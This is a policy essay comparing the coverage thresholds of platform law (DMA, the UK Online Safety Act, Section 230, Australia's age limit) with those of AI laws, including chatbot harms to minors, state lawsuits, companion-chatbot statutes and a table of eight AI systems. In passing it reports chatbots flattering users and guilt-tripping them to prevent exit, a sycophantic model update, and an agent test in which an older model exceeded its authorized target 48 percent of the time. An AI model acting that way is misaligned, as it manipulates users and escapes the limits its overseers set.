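The company's position must also be entrenched, which the law presumes if the company has met the user conditions for three years. A company can try to rebut this presumption, according to the news site EUbusiness, and the Commission can investigate a company that falls below the thresholds. The AI Act treats its compute threshold in much the same way.

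In May 2026, the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 services belonging to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Several of these companies challenged the Commission in court. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that the Commission had overestimated its position in Europe, and lost in July 2024 (Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA*). Apple argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services. The General Court ruled in July 2026 that they were one service because they all connect developers with users (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). If Apple had won, it could have counted each store's users separately, and some stores might have fallen below the threshold.

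Ruling on Meta's challenge, the court upheld the designation of its Messenger app but annulled the one for Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had not explained its reasoning well enough. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that the annulment had little effect because the Commission had already dropped Marketplace when its user numbers fell.

Cloud computing does not fit the numerical test well. A bank that rents servers from Amazon is one customer, however many people use the bank's app. Even so, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on December 8, 2026. It had announced its preliminary view in June, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). There it accepted that neither service met the thresholds and relied instead on their entrenched customers, the cost of switching to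 a competitor, and their AI tools and partnerships. *Clouded Judgment*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, objects that this confuses size with gatekeeping. High switching costs are evidence of more than size, but a company can't predict how much weight officials will give them.

The Commission has fined three companies under the DMA, for a total of €1.59 billion. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025. The largest fine was €890 million for Google in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Google had ranked its own shopping and travel services above competitors' and had stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

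### The UK's categories

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies its basic duties to services of any size. Any service with links to the UK that lets users share content must assess the risk of illegal material, and must protect children if they are likely to use it. The Act covers a hobby forum with 200 members, although the regulator, Ofcom, expects less of it than of Facebook.

Additional duties depend on size and features. A service falls into Category 1, which has the most duties, if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly UK users, about half the population. The threshold is 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's posts, because sharing spreads material faster. Category 2A covers search engines with more than 7 million users, and Category 2B covers services with direct messaging and more than 3 million users.

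Parliament had changed the bill to let ministers put a small service in Category 1 because of its features alone. The government nevertheless set a minimum number of users in every condition, and campaigners objected that small forums encouraging suicide would avoid the strictest rules. This is a good objection because a forum with a few thousand members can be far more dangerous to each member than a large social network is to each user. The basic duties on illegal content still apply to such a forum.

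The Category 1 conditions were built around popular social networks but apparently also cover Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged them because it feared having to verify the identity of volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025 but warned that its decision did not allow Ofcom and the government to impose rules that would seriously disrupt Wikipedia.

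Ofcom's early fines were against much smaller companies than the EU's were. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and in December it fined AVS Group, which ran pornography sites, £1 million over inadequate age checks. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that Britain could not impose such rules on an American company. Writing a coverage test that includes foreign websites is easier than collecting fines from them.

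### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law covers services that have online social interaction as a significant purpose and let users interact with each other and post material. Government rules exempt services used mainly for messaging, games, education, health or professional networking. The law has no user threshold, so it covers a new platform from its first day.

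Disputes over the law are therefore mainly about a service's purpose. The Australian government first planned to exempt YouTube, then decided in July 2025 to include it, over the company's objection that YouTube was a video platform and not social media. Reddit, another of the ten platforms the regulator initially named, asked Australia's High Court in December 2025 to overturn the law or exempt Reddit from it. Reddit argued that its forums are organized around topics rather than users' friends, and that the law restricts political communication.

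By January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the regulator. That shows the companies acted quickly, but not how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child may have had several accounts and may since have opened another with a false age.

### The American exception

In the United States, the most important coverage test determines which companies get legal protection, not which have duties. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that nobody may treat an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not the platform. The protection has exceptions for matters such as federal crimes and copyright, but none based on size, so it applies equally to Facebook and to a local newspaper's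 comment section.

The First Amendment limits the duties states can impose on platforms. A 2021 Texas law restricted how platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users could moderate posts, and a similar Florida law covered companies with over $100 million in revenue or 100 million users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but most justices said that choosing and arranging posts in a feed is a form of expression. A precise size threshold does not protect a law from a First Amendment challenge if the duty it imposes restricts speech.

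Some narrower laws have survived court challenges. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. That year, a federal appeals court also largely refused to block California's limits on "addictive feeds" for children. The Supreme Court also upheld a federal law that was far from technology neutral. It named TikTok and its owner, and required that the app be sold or banned because of concerns about China's access to Americans' data.

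Because the United States has few general safety rules for social media, people have turned to lawsuits, and Section 230 limits what they can argue. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car that had been traveling at over 100 miles per hour. An appeals court let the case proceed because the complaint was about Snap's design, not anything a user had posted.

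It is less clear whether a recommendation algorithm counts as design. In 2024 one federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when it recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. Another held in 2025 that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize a mass murderer. The same feature could therefore expose a company to damages in Pennsylvania but not in South Carolina.

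Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that the company had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their products compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta 70 percent responsible. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, since Section 230 would have blocked a case about the videos themselves. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

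The Los Angeles case matters more than its $6 million award suggests, because thousands of similar claims are pending. But a jury decides what one company owed one person, years after the injury. The verdict doesn't set rules for how other companies design their feeds, and another jury may decide differently on similar facts.

### Exposure and potential

A user count is a good guide to harms that affect a small share of users. If a feature seriously injures one in every 100,000 users in a month, it injures 450 people on a service with 45 million users and five on a service with 500,000. The harm from scam advertisements, compulsive use and the sale of faulty goods also grows with the audience, so a regulator with limited staff can prevent the most harm by starting with the largest services.

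The risk of a catastrophe depends much less on the number of users. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon with a model's help, a million users are about 63 percent likely to include at least one such person, and 45 million are almost certain to. Going from one million users to 45 million multiplies the number of scam victims by 45 but raises this probability by little more than half.

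Rules based on user counts also take effect late. WhatsApp Channels' average user count exceeded the DSA's threshold in the first half of 2025. The Commission designated it in January 2026, and the extra duties began in mid-May, more than ten months after the counting period ended. That delay is tolerable for a product whose owner can change the feed or remove an advertisement afterwards, but it would be far more serious for a model whose weights anyone can download.

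A developer knows a model's training compute before release, but that figure is almost no help in predicting how many lonely teenagers will talk to it. A legislature worried about both kinds of harm has good reason to use both training compute and number of users, each for its own set of duties.

### Are platforms uncontrolled?

People who want stricter AI laws sometimes point to social media as an industry that governments failed to control. That criticism was fair for most of the industry's history. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began imposing duties on the largest platforms only in 2023, by which time billions of people were using these services.

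It still describes much of American federal law. Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as a 1998 law on data about children under 13 and the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. It has not imposed a general duty to assess or reduce the risks of a recommendation feed. The New Mexico penalty, though large for a state case, was less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024.

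Officials in Europe, Britain and Australia can now demand internal documents, order changes and impose fines that would hurt even the largest companies. A fine of 6 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, for example, would be nearly $10 billion. Officials can still be criticized for using these powers slowly and for relying heavily on companies to report their own risks. A new AI law could have the same weaknesses, whatever test it used to decide whom to regulate.

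## Whether chatbots should face stricter rules than social media

Some people conclude from the history of social media that lawmakers should regulate AI early, before companies and customers depend on it. Others think it is inconsistent to burden chatbots with new duties while social media platforms, whose harms are well documented, have so few. Both arguments assume that the two products are alike. They are alike in some ways, since a 14-year-old can lose sleep over Instagram or over a chatbot character, but very different in others.

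### The claim that lawmakers acted too late

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a Senate hearing on AI that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". He wanted Congress to act on AI before the risks became real. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. In September 2025, the parents of two boys who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified before another Senate panel. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also drew the comparison with social media, telling the senators that the country had not acted decisively on it and that children were suffering as a result.

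David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to time regulation well. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example, Collingridge cited a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust from untarred roads.

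He recommended decisions that a government can easily reverse if they prove wrong. He did not conclude that governments should always act early, since an early law on cars might have dealt mainly with the dust they raised.

Social media fits Collingridge's account, although Congress acted early. It gave platforms Section 230 protection ten years before Facebook opened to the general public. Two years after Section 230, it passed a law on children's data that protects only those under 13, and 13 is still the usual minimum age for an American account. Companies built their businesses around both laws, which made the laws hard to change. This history therefore supports early rules that are easy to correct, such as a duty to report accidents or a law with a sunset clause. It gives much less support to an early ban or grant of immunity.

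For chatbots, the early period may already be over. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI puts AI at over a third of US market value, which gives many investors and pension funds a reason to oppose costly rules. The harms to individual users are also partly known, so a legislature can address them without guessing.

The argument for acting early is stronger when the potential harm is catastrophic. A company can correct bad tax advice from its chatbot and pay the customer back, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, lawmakers would get evidence that a law was needed only when people died.

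### The claim that it is unfair to single out chatbots

If the law regulates ChatGPT more strictly than TikTok, OpenAI may have a fair complaint about unequal treatment. But weak rules for TikTok do not show that ChatGPT is safe. They may only show that TikTok needs stronger rules, and lawmakers could answer the complaint by adding them.

The complaint deserves more weight when the harm is the same. A state that requires a chatbot to interrupt a teenager after three hours should be able to explain why it does not require the same of an endless video feed. California can mostly answer this because Governor Newsom signed laws on both on the same day in October 2025. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and AB 56 requires health warnings on social media starting in January 2027. Under AB 56, a child sees a warning on first opening the app each day and again after three hours of use.

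Platforms in the United States are also not as unregulated as they were. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 47 states over the effects of its products on teenagers (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Under the terms listed in The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps will block them from midnight to 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, according to Scientific American.

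The terms that now apply to Meta, the country's largest social media company, limit teenagers' time more strictly than California's chatbot law, which requires chatbot makers only to issue a reminder every three hours.

But the settlement covers only Meta, which will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. Meta will pay roughly $5 billion more only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar or tighter limits and make comparable payments. A new social network would have none of Meta's duties under the settlement.

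OpenAI makes a narrower complaint about fairness. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable argument for a statute, because lawsuits reach companies one at a time, but it is not a defense to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

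### How the two products differ

On a social network, other people write most of what a user reads, and the company decides what to show first. A chatbot company trained the system that writes the answer. Users share some of the responsibility, especially if they work hard to get around the safeguards, but a teenager who asks for help with a diet and gets a dangerous reply did not write that reply. This is a good reason to hold chatbot companies more responsible for content than social media companies are.

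A chatbot company also has more control over what its product says than a social media company has over what its users post. Facebook has to find harmful posts among billions written by other people, while OpenAI can change how its model behaves in every conversation with one update. A faulty update can also affect everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

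Conversations with a chatbot are private, which spares a teenager the public humiliation that makes bullying on social media so painful. But classmates, parents and researchers can see many social media posts and may notice that something is wrong, whereas usually only the user and the company can see a chat. A law can require the company to watch for signs of self-harm, though users then lose some privacy because software has to scan very personal messages.

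Chatbots may be more persuasive than social media. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation moved people's political opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. By contrast, when Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, they found no significant change in political attitudes. The experiments measured different things, since reordering a feed is a much weaker intervention than arguing with someone. The British participants were also paid to take part, and people outside an experiment can end the conversation when they like.

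Both social media and chatbots can encourage compulsive use. Social media companies use endless scrolling and notifications, while a chatbot can flatter users or act hurt when they want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, the apps gave manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, in about two-fifths of cases. Advertising gives companies a further reason to keep people talking. OpenAI recently announced that advertisers will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

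OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, Levy reported. That is far below Meta's new two-hour limit, but some teenagers could still be heavy users. If 95 percent of teenagers spent 7 minutes a day on a chatbot and the other 5 percent spent two and a half hours, the average would be about 14 minutes.

Chatbots and social media differ most in the risk of catastrophic misuse. In 2018 United Nations investigators said social media had played a determining role in the mass violence in Myanmar, where Facebook carried incitement against the Rohingya minority and the army's attacks drove more than 700,000 people from the country. That violence depended on an army, whereas the fear about frontier models is that one could give a small group the expertise it lacks for a catastrophic attack, or carry out an attack itself.

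These differences favor stricter rules for chatbots only on some subjects. A chatbot company should bear more responsibility for what its product writes than a social media company does for what its users post. Both should have similar duties to address compulsive use by children. Social media has no close counterpart to the risk of a catastrophic attack, so how governments treated Facebook is a poor guide to regulating frontier models.

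### Evidence of harm to minors

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots, and with better methods. Some of the studies below are of college students and adults, because good experiments on children are rare.

| Study | Design | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski (2019), digital technology | Analysis of three large surveys | 355,358 adolescents | Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being |
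| Riehm and colleagues (2019), social media | Survey that followed the same people over time | 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 | Three to six hours a day went with about 1.6 times the relative risk of symptoms such as anxiety and depression |
| Braghieri and colleagues (2022), Facebook | Comparison of colleges that got Facebook earlier and later | US college students | Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations |
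| Common Sense Media (2025), AI companions | One-time survey | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 72% had tried one; about a third of users had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025), ChatGPT | 60 risky prompts, repeated | 1,200 answers, no real teenagers | 53% of answers contained harmful content |
| Fang and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT | Four-week randomized experiment | 981 adults | People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it |

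The 0.4 percent figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 between technology use and well-being. This is evidence against the idea that screens are ruining a whole generation, but it is compatible with severe harm to a few children. If an app made one child in a thousand seriously ill, the average for all children would hardly change.

Braghieri and colleagues have the most convincing evidence of causation, because Facebook spread from college to college in stages and students had little control over when it arrived. But those students used the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, which had no endless video and very few child users.

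The chatbot studies provide weaker evidence of cause. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use them, so lonely people may have talked more. The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows that ChatGPT's safeguards often failed, but it did not measure how often children ask such questions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million people at 800 million users. Many of them would have been in distress anyway. In a 2023 government survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

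Some young people also find chatbots useful. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 percent had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those users, 93 percent found the advice helpful. Advice that users find helpful can still be bad, but a complete ban for minors would take away something that many of them value.

This evidence supports cheap precautions, such as tested procedures for conversations about suicide, because the failures are easy to reproduce and could lead to death. It doesn't show that chatbots harm the average teenager more than social media does.

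### Whether platform law covers chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the EU's strictest online safety laws. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

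The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function does this and has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. But many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that the law should now apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

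The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan points out that platform law rests on safe harbor, the principle that a company is not liable for material its users upload. Applying this principle to a chatbot would imply that somebody else had written its answers. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the Act's main categories, which cover companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) also examines how the Act applies to ChatGPT.

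Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the EU's strictest platform rules could cover conversations with ChatGPT as well as its search service. OpenAI must assess risks from the search service and "related systems", and the chat function could qualify as one. If the Commission accepts this reading, OpenAI will have to examine emotional dependence as well as bad search results. Otherwise, the rules will not cover the chat function, which is the part of ChatGPT that worries parents most.

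Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites, and services where users can share their own bots or generated text with others. The Act did not clearly cover private conversations with a bot that offers neither feature.

In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from liability only for information that someone else provided, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a new paragraph seems to fit that definition, so the protection probably does not apply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the two politicians who wrote the statute, have said something similar. The company has a better claim to protection when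 its chatbot copies a sentence from a website, and a summary of several websites falls somewhere in between.

Losing Section 230 protection does not automatically make a company liable. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist who read the claim did not believe it.

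### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. A similar distinction let parents sue Snap over its speed filter. It is harder to draw for a chatbot, because a character's affectionate manner is a design choice but is also expressed in words.

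Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Kentucky sued Character Technologies that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called this the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

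In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* lists product liability, negligence and deceptive practices among the suit's claims. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. States made similar claims against Meta.

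*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the states' strategy to New Mexico's case against Meta. In August a judge there added $567 million to the jury's penalties, for a total of $942 million. Consumer protection law works well for the states because they can focus on what a company said about its product, without having to settle who is the author of a chatbot's answer. But a company could weaken a deception claim by selling the same chatbot with fewer promises.

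OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. It can also point to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards that it introduced in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

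The suits also cover rogue agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about the hack of Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Consumer protection law has no compute threshold or minimum number of deaths, so the states can raise the hack even though it apparently did not trigger California's reporting rule.

They are also asking judges to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. That is a broad use of a law about honest selling. A judge in Iowa or Idaho would have to decide a technical question that researchers have not settled, and the order would bind OpenAI but none of its competitors.

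### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. As enacted, the laws share some requirements but define these chatbots differently.

| | California SB 243 | New York's AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Definition in brief | AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations | AI designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters |
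| Main exclusions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help; limited video game characters; simple voice assistants | Customer service; internal business tools; systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Duties to all users | A procedure for suicidal users; a notice that the bot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | A procedure for suicidal users; a notice that the bot is not human, repeated every three hours |
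| Extra duties to known minors | A reminder every three hours; measures against sexual content | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law mentions training compute, because a person can become attached to a very simple program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. It had no training, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A modern companion app could run on a model like Llama 3 8B, whose training took less than a hundredth of the operations set by California's frontier threshold. A compute test would exclude that app and might cover a far larger model that only writes software.

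The duties also suit the company that runs the app better than the one that trained the model. The app company writes the character's personality, decides what the character remembers, and knows how long each user has been talking to it. If the company rented the model from another developer, it probably doesn't know how much compute was used in training.

SB 243 probably covers ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT. Its test is whether a chatbot is capable of meeting social needs, even if the company sells it for something else. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and answers warmly can meet those needs for a lonely user. The exclusion for work tools applies only to bots used solely for work, and people use general assistants for much more than that. A company could still argue that its product is too impersonal to sustain a relationship, and the statute gives judges little guidance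 on that question.

New York's definition is narrower. It covers an assistant only if it does all three things listed, including asking questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. ChatGPT might do so in a conversation about a divorce but not in one about a spreadsheet. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT falls under the exclusion for systems designed and marketed mainly for research and efficiency. The attorney general could respond with evidence of how people use ChatGPT, though the exclusion refers to design and marketing rather than use.

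California's wider wording is better for such light duties. If it covers an assistant that nobody treats as a friend, the company only has to prepare for suicidal users and remind some teenagers that they are talking to a machine. Under New York's wording, a companion app could fall outside the law by dropping one feature, its unprompted questions about feelings, even if its users remained just as attached to it.

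The wide definition would be harder to defend if California used it to ban companion chatbots for minors, because the ban could also take away the assistant a child uses for homework. A legislature could instead prohibit specific behavior by any chatbot, such as claiming to be in love with a child or discouraging the child from talking to parents.

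## Eight AI systems tested against each rule

Seven of the eight systems compared here exist. The eighth, a companion app, is invented but runs on a real model. Most of the compute figures for the largest models are outside estimates, because developers rarely publish their own. According to Our World in Data, a research site, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

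Epoch AI also grades how far off each estimate could be. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, nine times out of ten the true figure should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. California's threshold is only ten times the EU's, so it is often impossible to tell from a speculative estimate which of the two a model has crossed.

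### The systems and their training compute

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. If the estimate is ten times too high, the real total is just below California's threshold. Even if the estimate is 31 times too high, the total is still above the EU's threshold.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the example of a frontier model below 10^26. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said most of the company's 2026 models were below that level but did not name them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that his statement covers post-training as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably among these models. Nesov, an informed outsider, had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for this generation, well above California's threshold,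 and revised the estimate to below the threshold because of McCandlish's statement.

The number format used in training adds to the uncertainty. Developers can train with shorter, less precise numbers, and by Nesov's figures Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch counts both kinds of operation equally, and the statutes do not distinguish between them. Two companies could therefore run the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ more than fourfold.

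Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B are both small enough to run on a phone, but they fall on opposite sides of the EU's lower threshold. *UberWeb* puts the Llama model's training at 5.4 × 10^22 operations. The Qwen model is not much bigger, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which brings its total to 3.7 × 10^23.

The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made it in early 2025 by fine-tuning one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI lists 6.3 × 10^24 operations for a Llama 3 model of that size, and the fine-tuning added very little. Epoch also estimated the same figure from benchmark scores, as it does for developers that don't disclose their training compute, and got 2.0 × 10^25. A regulator using that method would have wrongly put the model above the EU's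 higher threshold.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, generates DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial genes, applies the usual 6 × N × D formula to DNA models, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2. That is 22 times the biological threshold in President Biden's revoked order. But *C3P* also gives a reason for caution about judging such models by compute. A DNA model with 149 million parameters did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 at finding bacterial genes that are regulated together.

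Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, each capable of 275 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have done 2.1 × 10^22 operations in that time. Chips run below full speed during training, so the real total is lower.

In 2024, Meta's engineers described a recommendation system with 1.5 trillion parameters. They compared the compute of their largest training runs with that of GPT-3 and Llama 2, which suggests 3 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^23 operations. The usual formula for training compute does not work here because most of the parameters are in lookup tables, and each recommendation uses only a few rows. The comparison assumes that the system ranks posts on Facebook or Instagram.

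The invented companion app has two million European users and runs on Llama 3 8B, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Its maker fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of dialogue, adding about 5 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original total.

### The results

In the table, (e) marks an answer that depends on an estimate, and (r) marks one that depends on a debatable interpretation of a law or a test result. The last column uses the EU's count of monthly users.

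| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^23 and generates language, images or video | Every LLM | Over $500 million revenue and 10^26 | Demonstrated dangerous capability | 45 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | Yes (e) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (e) | Yes (r) | Yes (r) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | No (e) | Yes (e) | Yes | Yes | No (e) | Yes (r) | No (e) |
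| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.4 × 10^22 | No | No | No (e) | Yes | No | No | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes (r) | Yes | No | No (r) | No |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | No (r) | No (r) | No | No (r) | No |
| GraphCast | Below 2.1 × 10^22 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Meta's recommender | 3 to 8 × 10^23 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Companion app | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No (r) | Yes (r) | No | No | No |

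The revenue condition makes no difference to these eight systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more than $500 million. The two compute thresholds give different results only for Claude Opus 4.8, whose training compute nobody outside Anthropic knows.

The distilled model shows that the 10^25 threshold is only loosely related to ability. By DeepSeek's figures, it solved 70 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, six times the distilled model's total, so the threshold covers only the model that scored lower. Skill at mathematics is not itself dangerous, but the example suggests that a distilled model could also outperform a model above the threshold in a field that is. Adding the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, would bring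 the distilled model's total to 9.6 × 10^24, still slightly below the threshold.

The capability column is the most open to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. It also describes a test, prompted by the Hugging Face hack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. A law based on capability would clearly cover Astra, but one based on how a model tends to behave might cover only Sol.

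The best evidence on Claude comes from an earlier model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, with people approving the main steps. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to cyberattacks without "meaningful human oversight", and lawyers could argue about whether those approvals met that standard.

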